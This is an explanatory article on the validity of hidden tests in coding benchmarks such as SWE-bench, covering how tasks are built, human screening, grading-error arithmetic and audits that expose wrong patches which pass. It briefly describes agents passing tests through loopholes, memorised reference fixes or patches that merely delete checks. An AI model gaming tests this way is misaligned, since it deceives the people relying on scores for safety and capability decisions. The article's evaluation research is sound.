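# Do the hidden tests in coding benchmarks built from real software issues measure the ability to fix software?

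## How an issue and its fix become a graded task

Coding benchmarks are sets of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Many take their tasks from the history of real software projects. Researchers take a problem that a user reported and a developer fixed, and give it to an AI agent, a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. They then run tests that the agent never sees, and the score is the share of problems for which the agent's fix passes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set this pattern, and many later benchmarks follow it at larger scale or in other programming languages. Whether the score measures the ability to fix software depends on where the tests come from and which fixes they accept.

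### Issues, patches and tests

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every change. Many projects host theirs publicly on the website GitHub, where anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can post an issue, a message that describes the problem. To solve it, a developer writes a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, review the pull request, often ask for revisions, and merge it once they are satisfied.

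Pull requests usually contain tests as well. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the project's code and compares the result with the expected one. Developers collect a project's tests in a suite and rerun it after changes to catch repairs that break something else.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, includes a simple example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers' pull request fixed the function and added a test that calls `kernS` on that text and checks that it returns the right expression. The test fails on the old code because the call crashes. It passes on the fixed code and would pass with any other fix that makes the function return the right expression.

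### The SWE-bench pipeline

Jimenez and colleagues began with 12 popular Python projects, including SymPy, the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have more thorough tests. They collected the projects' pull requests from GitHub, 93,139 in total.

A pull request became a candidate only if maintainers had merged it, its text linked it to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and it changed at least one file with a word such as "test" in its path. This left 11,407 candidates. For each one, a script turned the edits to test files into the hidden tests and all other edits into the reference fix, which many papers call the gold patch. The text of the issue became the task statement. The agent works on a copy of the project as it stood just before the pull request.

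For the last filter, the researchers installed the old version of each candidate's project, added the developers' new tests and ran them. Then they applied the reference fix and ran the same tests again. They compared the two logs to sort every test into one of four groups.

| Result on the old code | Result after the reference fix | Group | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Fail-to-pass | Must pass: shows that the patch addresses the issue |
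| Pass | Pass | Pass-to-pass | Must pass: shows that existing behaviour survives |
| Fail | Fail | Fail-to-fail | None |
| Pass | Fail | Pass-to-fail | None |

Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate that failed to install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in five of the candidates and one in forty of the original pull requests. More than half of the tasks come from Django and SymPy.

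The number of tests varies widely between tasks. The average task has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests and 120.8 tests in total, but a few extreme cases pull these averages up (one task has 1,633 fail-to-pass tests). The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test is the only check that the issue was fixed. The grading script runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, so it doesn't detect damage to parts of the project that are tested in other files.

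To grade an agent, the script adds the hidden tests to the old code, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*). The best model in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when it relied on an ordinary search tool to find the relevant files.

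This procedure checks the tests against only one patch, the developers' own. The two runs establish that the tests fail without that patch and pass with it, but not what result they will give for an agent's patch, which produces a third version of the code.

### Automating the pipeline

In 2023 the researchers worked out by hand how to install each release of each project. Later teams used AI models for this, which made far larger collections possible. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, without a person checking each task.

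| Stage | Pull requests left | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Contains tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also links to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Project meets thresholds for popularity and activity | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Installs, runs and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three repeated runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

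Requiring a linked issue removes more than 90% of the pull requests that reach that stage, and trying to install and run the project removes a slightly larger share of those that reach it. An AI agent had one session per project to install it and get its tests running, by trying commands, reading the error messages and trying again. It succeeded for about one project in five. The sessions for all 21,692 projects cost roughly $1,900 in model usage. Badertdinov and colleagues also departed from SWE-bench by running each project's full test suite, which catches changes that break distant parts of the code. They ran the tests repeatedly to remove tasks with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code is the same.

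Judging the issue text is harder to automate. Three language models read each issue, and a task was kept only if all three rated the text adequate. This removed a fifth of the tasks at that stage. Badertdinov and colleagues had tested the models' instructions on 1,699 SWE-bench issues that software developers had already rated. With the chosen instructions, a single model was right about 83% of the issues it flagged as unclear, but it found only 10% of the issues that the developers considered unclear. Three models will catch more unclear issues than one does, but many vague task statements probably remain in the collection.

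The team then had seven models attempt 300 of the tasks and studied the failures. Some correct-looking fixes failed because the tests relied on a name that the issue never mentioned, and some issues linked to web pages that an agent might not be able to open. With a language model's help, the team checked every task for such problems and flagged those that had them. On samples with a similar mix of languages and patch sizes, Google's Gemini model solved 34% of the unflagged tasks in at least one of three tries, compared with 4% of the flagged ones. Some of this gap may exist because the flagged tasks were harder in other ways, since the samples were matched only on language and patch size. But the gap is large, and the other models the team compared showed it too.

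These collections are used mainly to train models. A model attempts a task, receives a reward if the tests pass, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. A faulty test therefore distorts what models learn as well as how researchers rank them.

The same group has since added a stage in which AI models repair the tasks. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) used one model to attempt each task, a second to compare the attempt with the task statement, the tests and the reference fix, and a third to revise the tests or clarify the statement. These rounds ended only when three judge models in turn had accepted the task. The 237 accepted tasks needed 4.2 rounds of repair on average, and the team dropped 35 of them after a later check against 5,688 stored attempts, leaving 202. The starting pool deliberately included tasks with suspected but repairable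 faults, so the average does not show how much repair a typical task needs. The result does support the paper's premise that a reference fix passing its own tests is not enough to establish that the grading is reliable.

### Tests that fail because a name does not exist yet

One fault of the before-and-after comparison is that a test can fail on the old code without checking any behaviour, simply because it calls a function that the reference fix adds.

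*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case from attrs, a Python library. The reference fix added a function named `to_bool`, and the developers' tests import it by that name. Before the fix, the import fails, the test program stops with an error, and no tests run. After the fix, all 21 tests run and pass. An automatic pipeline records this as a change from failure to success. But an agent that writes a correct function and names it `to_boolean` will fail, because the tests import a name that only the developers' pull request contained.

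Guo and colleagues counted these cases, which they call "error2pass". They had three AI models build 1,030 runnable tasks from a pool of 671 issues, then compared the program's classification of each task with a manual reading of the test logs. The program marked 778 tasks as going from fail to pass. The manual reading confirmed 718 of them, and the other 60, about 8%, were all error2pass. Because the three models worked from the same pool, several of the 60 may come from one issue.

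SWE-bench partly addresses this problem by excluding every candidate whose test log from the old code contains an ImportError or AttributeError, which Python reports when a name is missing. The filter misses tests that call an existing function with a newly invented option, because Python reports a TypeError instead. It also misses tests that check the exact wording of a new message, because these produce ordinary test failures on the old code.

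Another remedy is to tell the agent the names the tests expect. Badertdinov and colleagues identify the functions and classes in each reference fix that the tests call, and supply their names and signatures (the inputs they take) along with the task. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, also adds required interfaces to the task statement. The agent then no longer has to guess the names, but it also learns something about how the developers designed their solution.

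### What the tests would have to do

The hidden tests of a task are valid if every patch that satisfies the task statement passes and every other patch fails. An overly strict test requires something that the statement leaves open, so some correct patches fail (false rejections). A weak test misses errors or omissions, so some wrong patches pass (false acceptances). The same suite can have both problems. The attrs tests reject a correct function if it has an unexpected name, and they might still accept a function with the right name that mishandles an input they don't cover.

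Under this definition, whether a test is fair depends on the task statement. If the attrs issue had specified a function named `to_bool`, it would have been reasonable for the test to import it. A benchmark's makers can therefore repair a task by either loosening the test or completing the statement.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of validity. Outcome validity, which corresponds to the definition above, means that the grader should report success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Task validity means that an agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. A task that agents can solve by looking up the answer violates task validity however good its tests are. They examined ten widely used agent benchmarks, from coding to web browsing,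 and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven.

Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, screened tasks that seemed hard and found 47 whose results are not evidence of difficulty. Of these, 14 had a broken reference solution, 8 ran into limits of the computing infrastructure, 4 could be passed only by exploiting a loophole, and 21 had no firm evidence that anyone could solve them.

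Readers may take a benchmark score as evidence of three different abilities. The narrowest is passing these particular tests, which the score measures directly. A broader one is resolving the issue, which the score measures only as far as the tests are valid. OpenAI infers the second from the first in its explanation of SWE-bench, where it writes that passing fail-to-pass tests "means the edit solves the issue". The broadest is producing a change that maintainers would accept. Maintainers also care whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and can be maintained by others, and a patch that behaves correctly in every respect can still fall short on these. Better tests of behaviour would not detect these shortcomings. Some newer benchmarks therefore combine tests with written criteria for code quality, as *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) notes.

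### How grading errors change a score

A short formula shows what false rejections and false acceptances do to a resolve rate. Let c be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong patches that they accept. The patches that pass are the correct ones that escape rejection plus the wrong ones that slip through:

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

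Suppose, purely for illustration, that r is 0.10 and a is 0.20, and that an agent attempts 100 tasks and writes 70 correct patches. The tests reject 7 of the 70 correct patches and accept 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so 69 patches pass. The score of 0.69 is close to the true rate of 0.70 because the errors nearly cancel out, but 13 of the 100 grades are wrong.

| Per 100 tasks | c = 0.70 | c = 0.90 | c = 1.00 |
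|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that pass | 63 | 81 | 90 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 69 | 83 | 90 |
| Correct patches that fail | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong grades in all | 13 | 11 | 10 |

An agent with 90 correct patches scores 83, so a true gap of 20 points between the two agents shrinks to 14. In general, the tests multiply every gap by 1 − r − a, which is 0.70 here. A perfect agent would score 90, and an agent that never wrote a correct patch would score 20. With these error rates, the score overstates the true share of correct patches when that share is below two thirds and understates it when it is above. The strongest current models score above two thirds on some of these benchmarks. On Longtail-SWE, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 81.5% over three attempts per task. As agents improve, false rejections make up more of the remaining error.

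The formula also helps readers interpret audits, because auditors usually start from patches that passed or from patches that failed. In the example with c = 0.70, someone who checks the 69 passing patches will find 6 wrong ones, or 9%, although the tests accept 20% of all wrong patches. For the stronger agent, someone who checks the 17 failures will find 9 correct patches, more than half, although the tests reject only 10% of all correct patches. The share of mistakes among the failures depends heavily on how good the agent is, so it is of little use for judging the tests unless the agent's ability is also known.

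Statisticians have long used the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers, and gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Solving the formula for c gives c = (score − a) / (1 − r − a). With a score of 0.69, c is 0.49 / 0.70, or 0.70, as expected. Finding r and a is difficult because someone has to determine by other means which patches in a sample are correct.

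Comparing two agents by their scores assumes that the tests make errors at the same rates for both, which may not be true. Suppose each agent writes 80 correct patches in 100, but one saw the reference fixes during training and tends to reproduce the names the developers chose in the code. If the tests reject 2% of that agent's correct patches and 10% of the other's, and accept 4 of each agent's 20 incorrect patches, the scores are 82.4 and 76. The scores differ by about six points even though the agents are equally good at resolving issues.

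One answer is to estimate the error rates for each agent separately. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used a similar method outside coding, to compare two conditions in an interactive test of language models. Correcting each condition's score separately reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2. With only 48 checked examples per condition, however, the corrected difference could plausibly be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. Using this method to tell which agent is better requires checking far more examples.

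### Why the scores matter for safety decisions

AI companies use evaluations of this kind to judge when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one measure of how well models can act on their own, under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It examined the benchmark to avoid underestimating or overestimating this ability, and concluded that SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were.

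The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced the broad category of model autonomy with narrower ones, including AI self-improvement, which concerns models that speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level in this category, which requires stricter security, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. At the "Critical" level, which covers fully automated AI research, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. To judge whether a model may have crossed a threshold, OpenAI first looks at automated tests, using scores set in advance.

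Such findings can affect decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the High level in self-improvement. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which required the company to put safeguards in place even for use by its own staff. Under the framework, no single benchmark determines a model's level. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs the automated results, considers how reliable the methods are, and can ask human experts to investigate further. When the results come from a coding benchmark, the group needs some idea of r and a, because too many false rejections can hide a capability that calls for safeguards, and too many false acceptances can suggest one that the model lacks.

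## Human screening of SWE-bench tasks: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's hidden tests had been checked only against the original developers' fixes. In 2024, OpenAI hired software developers to read the tasks and judge whether other correct fixes would also pass. In August of that year, it released 500 of the tasks that passed this screening as SWE-bench Verified. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this kind of screening, notes that AI companies came to quote their scores on this version when they released new models.

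OpenAI had found three faults in SWE-bench during testing. Some tests were too specific or had nothing to do with the issue, some issues were too vague, and some projects were so hard to install that tests failed regardless of the patch. The developers screened for the first two faults. To fix the third, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench wrote a new grading program that runs each task in a container, a sealed environment with the software the project needs.

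### How the developers rated the tasks

The 93 developers, all experienced in Python, rated 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. Three developers, working separately, then rated each task.

In its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, OpenAI told annotators to read the issue without following its links or reading the discussion below it, because the agent would see only the issue's text. The annotators then studied the reference fix and the new tests, gave two ratings from 0 to 3, and explained each in writing.

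| Rating | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass, but some unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | Vague, so it is unclear what success would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

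The raters also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer and noted whether the task had any other major problem. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three raters gave a rating of 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. It chose this rule because a rater can easily overlook a fault, and accepted that the rule would probably discard some good tasks.

At least one rater flagged the issue as unclear in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one flagged the tests as unfair to valid solutions in 61.1%. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31% had both flags. This overlap is unsurprising because a vague issue allows more valid solutions that the tests might reject. Of the about 540 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take more than an hour, and drew the rest at random to reach 500.

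### An unfair test and a fair one

The task scikit-learn-14520 comes from a user's question about `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns documents into numbers. The user noticed that one of its functions accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they had missed something. A developer could reasonably make the option work, remove it, or document that it has no effect.

The maintainers decided to phase out the `copy` option. Their test uses the option and requires a deprecation warning, which is a notice that a feature will be removed. The warning must contain the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence about removal in version 0.24. The issue mentions neither a warning nor a version, and the maintainers settled the wording in a discussion that the agent cannot see. An agent that makes the option work instead will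 fail, and so will one that adds a warning with different wording. The annotation instructions use this task as their example of a score of 2 for the issue and 3 for the tests.

By contrast, the test for the SymPy task about `kernS`, a function that crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`, checks the same example that the issue reports. OpenAI published this task as an example of a good one, with a rating of 0 on both scales. Both this test and the scikit-learn test check the outcome of a single call, but the right answer for `kernS` follows from algebra, while the scikit-learn maintainers had to choose theirs.

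### How far the raters agreed

Few tasks are as clear-cut as these two. Oliva and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between raters in OpenAI's published ratings. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. After reducing each rating to acceptable or not, they found an alpha of just over 0.2 for ratings of the issues and 0.41 for ratings of the tests. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on such labels.

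*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which used the same ratings to build a test set for automatic screening tools, shows how the raters' votes were split. All three raters called the issue unclear in only 61 tasks, although at least one did so in about 650. All three found fault with the tests in 321 tasks, and at least one did so in about 1,040. If OpenAI had removed a task for these faults only when all three raters agreed on one, it would have discarded at most 22% of the tasks. The 68.3% therefore depends heavily on the decision to count the harshest rating, and is a poor estimate of how many SWE-bench tasks are broken.

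The harsh rule protects well against individual lapses. If each rater independently caught a fault 60% of the time, all three would miss it only 6% of the time. The rule doesn't protect against faults that raters tend to accept, and tests that require an exact error message may be one of these. All three raters passed the tests of about 660 tasks, including every task in SWE-bench Verified. When two of the paper's authors reviewed these tasks, they dropped 148, either because the tests expected an exact error message that the issue did not give or because the two could not agree.

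That count probably includes some fair tests. In the paper's example, a Django task about badly formatted command-line errors, the test expects a line ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'". Django's argument parser is built on Python's standard one, which produces that wording automatically, so a developer who makes the obvious fix will match it. Raters' judgments about whether a detail is unstated therefore depend partly on how well they know the software.

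### Impossible tasks or merely hard ones

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified using Agentless, the best openly available scaffold (the software that lets a model read and edit code). OpenAI took the higher score as support for its suspicion that the original benchmark underestimated what agents could do. But removing the hardest tasks from a benchmark also raises scores, and SWE-bench Verified left out many of them.

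Developers estimated that 22.2% of the tasks they rated from the original benchmark would take an engineer more than an hour. Only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (9%) are that long, even though OpenAI kept as many of them as it could. About one in eight of the roughly 380 long tasks were included, compared with more than a third of the shorter ones. Larger changes tend to introduce more names, messages and design decisions that the tests can depend on.

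This shift alone cannot account for much of the rise. If GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks, its 16% score would have come entirely from the 77.8% of tasks that take under an hour, and it would have solved 20.6% of those. On a benchmark where 91% of tasks are that short, the same success rate gives a score of 18.7%. The loss of long tasks would therefore explain less than 3 of the 17 points.

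The two scores also give a rough estimate of how GPT-4o did on the kind of tasks the screening removed. If the rated tasks are typical of SWE-bench, about 32% of the benchmark would pass the screening, and solving 33.2% of that part contributes 10.5 points to the original score. The other 5.5 points must have come from tasks that would fail the screening, which means GPT-4o solved about 8% of them. That is about a quarter of its rate on the tasks that would pass, but it shows that the rest were not all impossible. Some were probably good tasks that one strict rater rejected. On others, GPT-4o may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the original fix from its training data.

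OpenAI argues, mainly from the time estimates, that the screening did more than select easier tasks. It sorted the tasks into four bands (under 15 minutes, up to an hour, one to four hours, and longer) and averaged the scores of several scaffolds in each. If the screening had only favoured easier tasks, the scores within each band would have stayed the same, as they roughly did for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier. With SWE-bench Verified, the scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

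The comparison works only if tasks in the same band are equally hard apart from their faults, and there are reasons to doubt it:

- The instructions told raters to imagine that a hopelessly ambiguous issue had been clarified before they estimated the time. A bug that takes an hour to make sense of and five minutes to fix could therefore land in the easiest band. Removing it raises that band's average even if a capable engineer would have worked it out.
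- The reference fixes were much longer in the tasks with tests that all three raters considered unfair. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives an average of 78 changed lines, compared with 14 where all three considered the tests fair. The averages cover all bands together, so they do not prove a difference within each one, but bands this wide leave plenty of room for it.
- The estimates themselves are rough. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

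The rise within bands is good evidence that the screening did more than remove long tasks, but it does not show how much of the rise came from fairer tests rather than simpler problems or clearer descriptions. Clearer descriptions affect what a score on SWE-bench Verified means, because working out what is wanted from a vague bug report is part of an engineer's job, and the screening deliberately removed most of that work.

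### What the raters were not asked

The instructions put the question about tests under the heading "False Negatives", meaning correct solutions that fail. Raters had to consider whether every reasonable solution would pass, but they had no scale for rating whether a wrong solution would fail. A rater who noticed a weak test could answer yes to the final question about other major problems and explain in a free-text box, and OpenAI mentions easily gamed tests as something to report there. But raters are much less likely to notice a fault they weren't asked to look for. According to the SWE-bench website, raters made sure "the test patches are correct", which is more than this procedure could ensure.

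A task's tests can accept an incorrect patch even if the task is correctly rated 0, because the rating concerns only correct solutions. For example, the new test in the `kernS` task, which was rated 0, checks one piece of text. A patch that handles that text correctly but fails on a slightly different one would pass.

The instructions also covered only the new tests, not the older tests in the same files that a patch must keep passing. Raters were not asked to write and run an alternative fix, so they had to imagine other solutions with the developers' solution in front of them. This may have made the developers' choices look more natural than they were.

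That kind of imagination takes knowledge of the project. OpenAI gave its raters time to explore each codebase but did not require earlier experience with it. Oliva and colleagues applied the same rubric to 840 tasks from another collection. Their seven raters were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience. The raters spent up to two hours getting to know each new project and met every week to discuss disagreements, but their weekly agreement about the tests never exceeded 0.39. It fell to about zero in the week when they rated tasks from SQLGlot, a database-language translator they did not know well. Oliva and colleagues concluded that labelling on this scale needs people who contribute to the projects. They estimated that OpenAI's screening had already taken about 2,265 hours, or about 27 minutes per rating.

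### Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining errors

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty after the screening. They expected a low figure because maintainers had accepted every reference fix and three people had checked every task.

To estimate the share of invalid tasks, they took the five best submissions on the public leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand for unclear issues and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. At the same rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved brought the total to 10%.

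They judged strictly to get an upper bound. For instance, one issue reported a failure with negative hours, and they counted the task as invalid because its tests also covered negative minutes, which many developers would have fixed at the same time. They thought a more lenient reading would bring the figure closer to 5%.

The weak point is the assumption that a task is sound if at least three of the five submissions solved it. An agent can pass an unfair test if it happens to make the same choice as the developers or saw their fix in training, and Brand and Denain rated the risk of such exposure as high. Later audits found more faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported faults in 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks, which amounts to about 16% of the whole benchmark. In Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), two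 AI judges flagged 23% of all 500 tasks as overly strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the estimate of 5% to 10% but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, some because their tests need network access, so the installation problems of 2024 have not all been solved.

These figures all concern tasks that a correct patch might fail. Brand and Denain looked for faults only in tasks that most agents had failed, and tests that accept wrong patches are unlikely to turn up there. They warned that some passing patches might introduce bugs the tests do not cover, which would make the reported scores too high.

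## Extra tests that expose wrong patches

OpenAI did not screen SWE-bench for weak tests, but several research teams have since searched for wrong patches among those that passed. Their estimates range from about 1% to about 30% of passing patches, because the teams put different amounts of effort into the search and defined a wrong patch differently.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automatic program repair faced this problem before language models could write patches. Their tools tried many small edits to a faulty program and kept any edit that passed the tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the output of three such tools and separated plausible patches from correct ones. A plausible patch gives the right output for every input in the test suite, while a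 correct patch also does so for inputs outside the suite. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains that a person has to judge correctness because projects rarely have a complete description of what their software should do.

According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016), only 5 of the 110 plausible patches from the tool GenProg were correct, along with 4 of 44 from RSRepair and 3 of 27 from AE. Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting a feature, which is enough to pass if the tests never use it. Qi and colleagues also found that most of the patches the tools' makers had reported as successes only appeared to pass, because the programs that ran the tests had errors.

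SWE-bench should do better than this, because its tests are hidden. The older tools could see the tests and kept searching until something passed.

### Comparing patches by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote using the SWE-agent scaffold and that passed the hidden tests for their SWE-bench tasks. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference fix and read the issue and its discussion.

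| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Wrong fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, but different from the reference fix | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference fix | 15 | 6.0% |

The team blamed weak tests for 78 of the patches (31%), which had wrong fixes, incomplete fixes or changes in a different place. The 82 patches with a leaked solution may be correct, but they are poor evidence of ability because an agent could have copied the solution. The user who reported SymPy issue 16669, for instance, included the code that fixes the bug. The count of 82 is probably too high, because it includes solutions that appeared only in the comments below an issue, which the standard task statement leaves out.

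Without all these patches, GPT-4's resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%. The paper also gives a corrected rate of 5.49%, apparently because it includes 35 patches that the benchmark had counted as successes although their logs did not confirm that every test passed.

Judging patches without running them can lead to mistakes. Developers can often fix a bug in more than one place, so a patch that changes a different file isn't necessarily wrong. Even the paper's main example of a wrong fix is doubtful. A Django class that stores a set of items in a dictionary needed a way to go through them in reverse. The reference fix reverses the dictionary, and the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues write that the outputs are entirely different, but reversing a dictionary in Python goes through its keys in reverse order, so on this description the two patches do the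 same thing.

The team also collected 548 newer tasks whose issues do not contain the solution. When GPT-4 attempted them with a basic scaffold that retrieves relevant files, 23 patches passed the tests, but the researchers judged only 4 of them correct. The tests still rejected most wrong patches, accepting 19 of about 544, or 3.5%. When an agent rarely succeeds, as GPT-4 did here, even a small share of false acceptances can outnumber its correct patches.

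### New tests from a language model

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write the missing tests. The model picked the files, functions and lines where a new test would fit, then wrote 61 versions of the tests for each task. The team ran these on the reference fix and on leaderboard agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had missed something.

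One such task comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to data points had to handle missing values. The original test had missing values in both x and y. A patch by an IBM agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed the new one, in which only x has a missing value.

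The team found insufficient tests in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 23 of SWE-bench Lite, with 13 tasks in both. The new tests rejected 92 passing patches on Verified and 170 on Lite. The paper's total of 345 wrong patches also includes those found after the team repaired SWE-bench's grading program. The program extracts the name and result of each test from a log, and it misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting such mistakes changed the lists of tests in more than half of the tasks and accounts for almost half of the 169 wrong patches on Verified.

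The effect on scores was small. Amazon's agent, which had led the Verified leaderboard, dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with an agent called devlo, which had dropped from 54.2%.

### Tests that separate a patch from the reference fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's full existing test suite, including the files that SWE-bench's grading leaves out. They ignored flaky tests, tests that the reference fix also failed, and tests of formatting conventions. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one of the remaining tests, which lowered the resolve rate by 4.5 percentage points. These failures are strong evidence that the patches broke something, because the projects' developers wrote the tests and the reference fix passes them.

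The researchers then looked for errors that no existing test catches. Their tool, PatchDiff, traces which functions lead to the changed code. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference fix, and instructs it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff keeps the test only if one patch passes it in all 20 runs and the other fails it at least once. It found such a test for 260 of the passing patches, or 29.6%.

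A difference in behaviour is not always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The difference came from something extra in the agent's patch in 27% of the cases and from something missing in 5%.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy. When the `evaluate` setting was off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The reference fix corrected the check and still applied it when the setting was off.

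In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users tried to save a figure with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects. The reference fix and the agent's patch both stop the crash. After a user loads the saved figure, its link to the drawing surface still works with the reference fix but is empty with the agent's patch. The issue does not specify what should happen to this link.

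If the sample is typical, 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong and the agents' scores are 6.4 points too high (6.2 in the abstract). These figures count every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, about 31% of passing patches would be wrong. Half of the 22 patches that the researchers judged wrong had passed the full set of developer tests, so running more of the existing tests would not catch every wrong patch.

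### SWE-ABS: attacking the tests

The lead author of UTBoost later took part in a much more thorough attempt. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find weaknesses in the tests and repair them:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases.
2. It reviews these tests for details that only the reference fix would match, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
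3. A program finds the code that the fix affects. It starts from the changed lines and follows the variables in both directions, to lines that supply values to the fix and to lines that use its results. It stays within the same function or class to keep the search manageable.
4. Another program records which of these lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes tests for the lines they miss.
5. GPT-5 writes up to two "mutants", patches that are subtly wrong on purpose but pass the original tests.
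6. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference fix.
7. If a mutant that behaves differently passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it and still accepts the reference fix. If a mutant that behaves the same fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

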